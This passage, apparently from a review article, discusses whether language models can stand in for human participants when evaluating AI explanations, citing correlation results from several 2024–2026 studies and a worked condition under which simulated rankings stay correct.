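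A simulated participant needs to have roughly the same limits as the people it replaces, because the size of an explanation's benefit depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked two language models of different strength to predict how a third would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model could already predict more of the answers without explanations. People in the study also predicted better with explanations.

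Some studies have compared simulated participants with real ones. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven language models to reproduce most of the conclusions of one human study. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. They compared how people and models ranked the explanations, rather than the scores they gave, using a correlation that runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average correlations for the five studies ranged from 0.51 to 0.76.

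One of the five studies was about decisions made with AI advice, and the average correlation for it was 0.67. In that study, people predicted incomes from census data best with an AI that showed similar examples, next best with no AI, and worst with an AI that showed which features mattered. All 14 models had a positive correlation, but only four reproduced the order of the three conditions exactly.

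Nine of the others had a correlation of 0.5, so they swapped two neighbours in the ranking. Because "no AI" was in the middle, either swap gets wrong whether one of the explained AIs is better than no AI. The comparison also had no label-only condition, so it can't show whether simulated participants would correctly estimate what an explanation adds to a label.

Kenny and colleagues also tested a task that involved inferring people's occupations from short biographies. The models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement, and the researchers left the task out of their main analysis. The same problem could affect many experiments on written reasoning, since current models can often answer the questions unaided. A weaker model would leave more room for improvement, but Hong and Roth's results suggest that the measured benefit would depend on which weaker model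 was used.

Simulated users can also be unreliable in other settings. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares them with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked an AI agent to carry out requests, and concludes that simulated users are poor substitutes. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to evaluate explanations on a large scale, but treats the results as an approximation that can justify running a human study but cannot replace one.

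Kenny and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the right ranking even when simulated scores are wrong. The simulation's errors for two displays must differ by less than the true gap between them:

|error₁ − error₂| < |true gap|.

Suppose people score 70% with the label only and 69% with an explanation, while simulated participants score 77% and 79%. The simulated scores are too high by 7 and 10 points. These errors differ by 3 points, which is more than the true gap of 1 point, and in this case the simulation wrongly ranks the explanation above the label alone.

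This condition is hard to meet for explanations, because the average benefit Haag found is so small. Collecting more simulated answers wouldn't help. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses were enough to recover about 93% of the comparisons in a model's own full ranking, but a stable ranking can still differ from the one people would produce.
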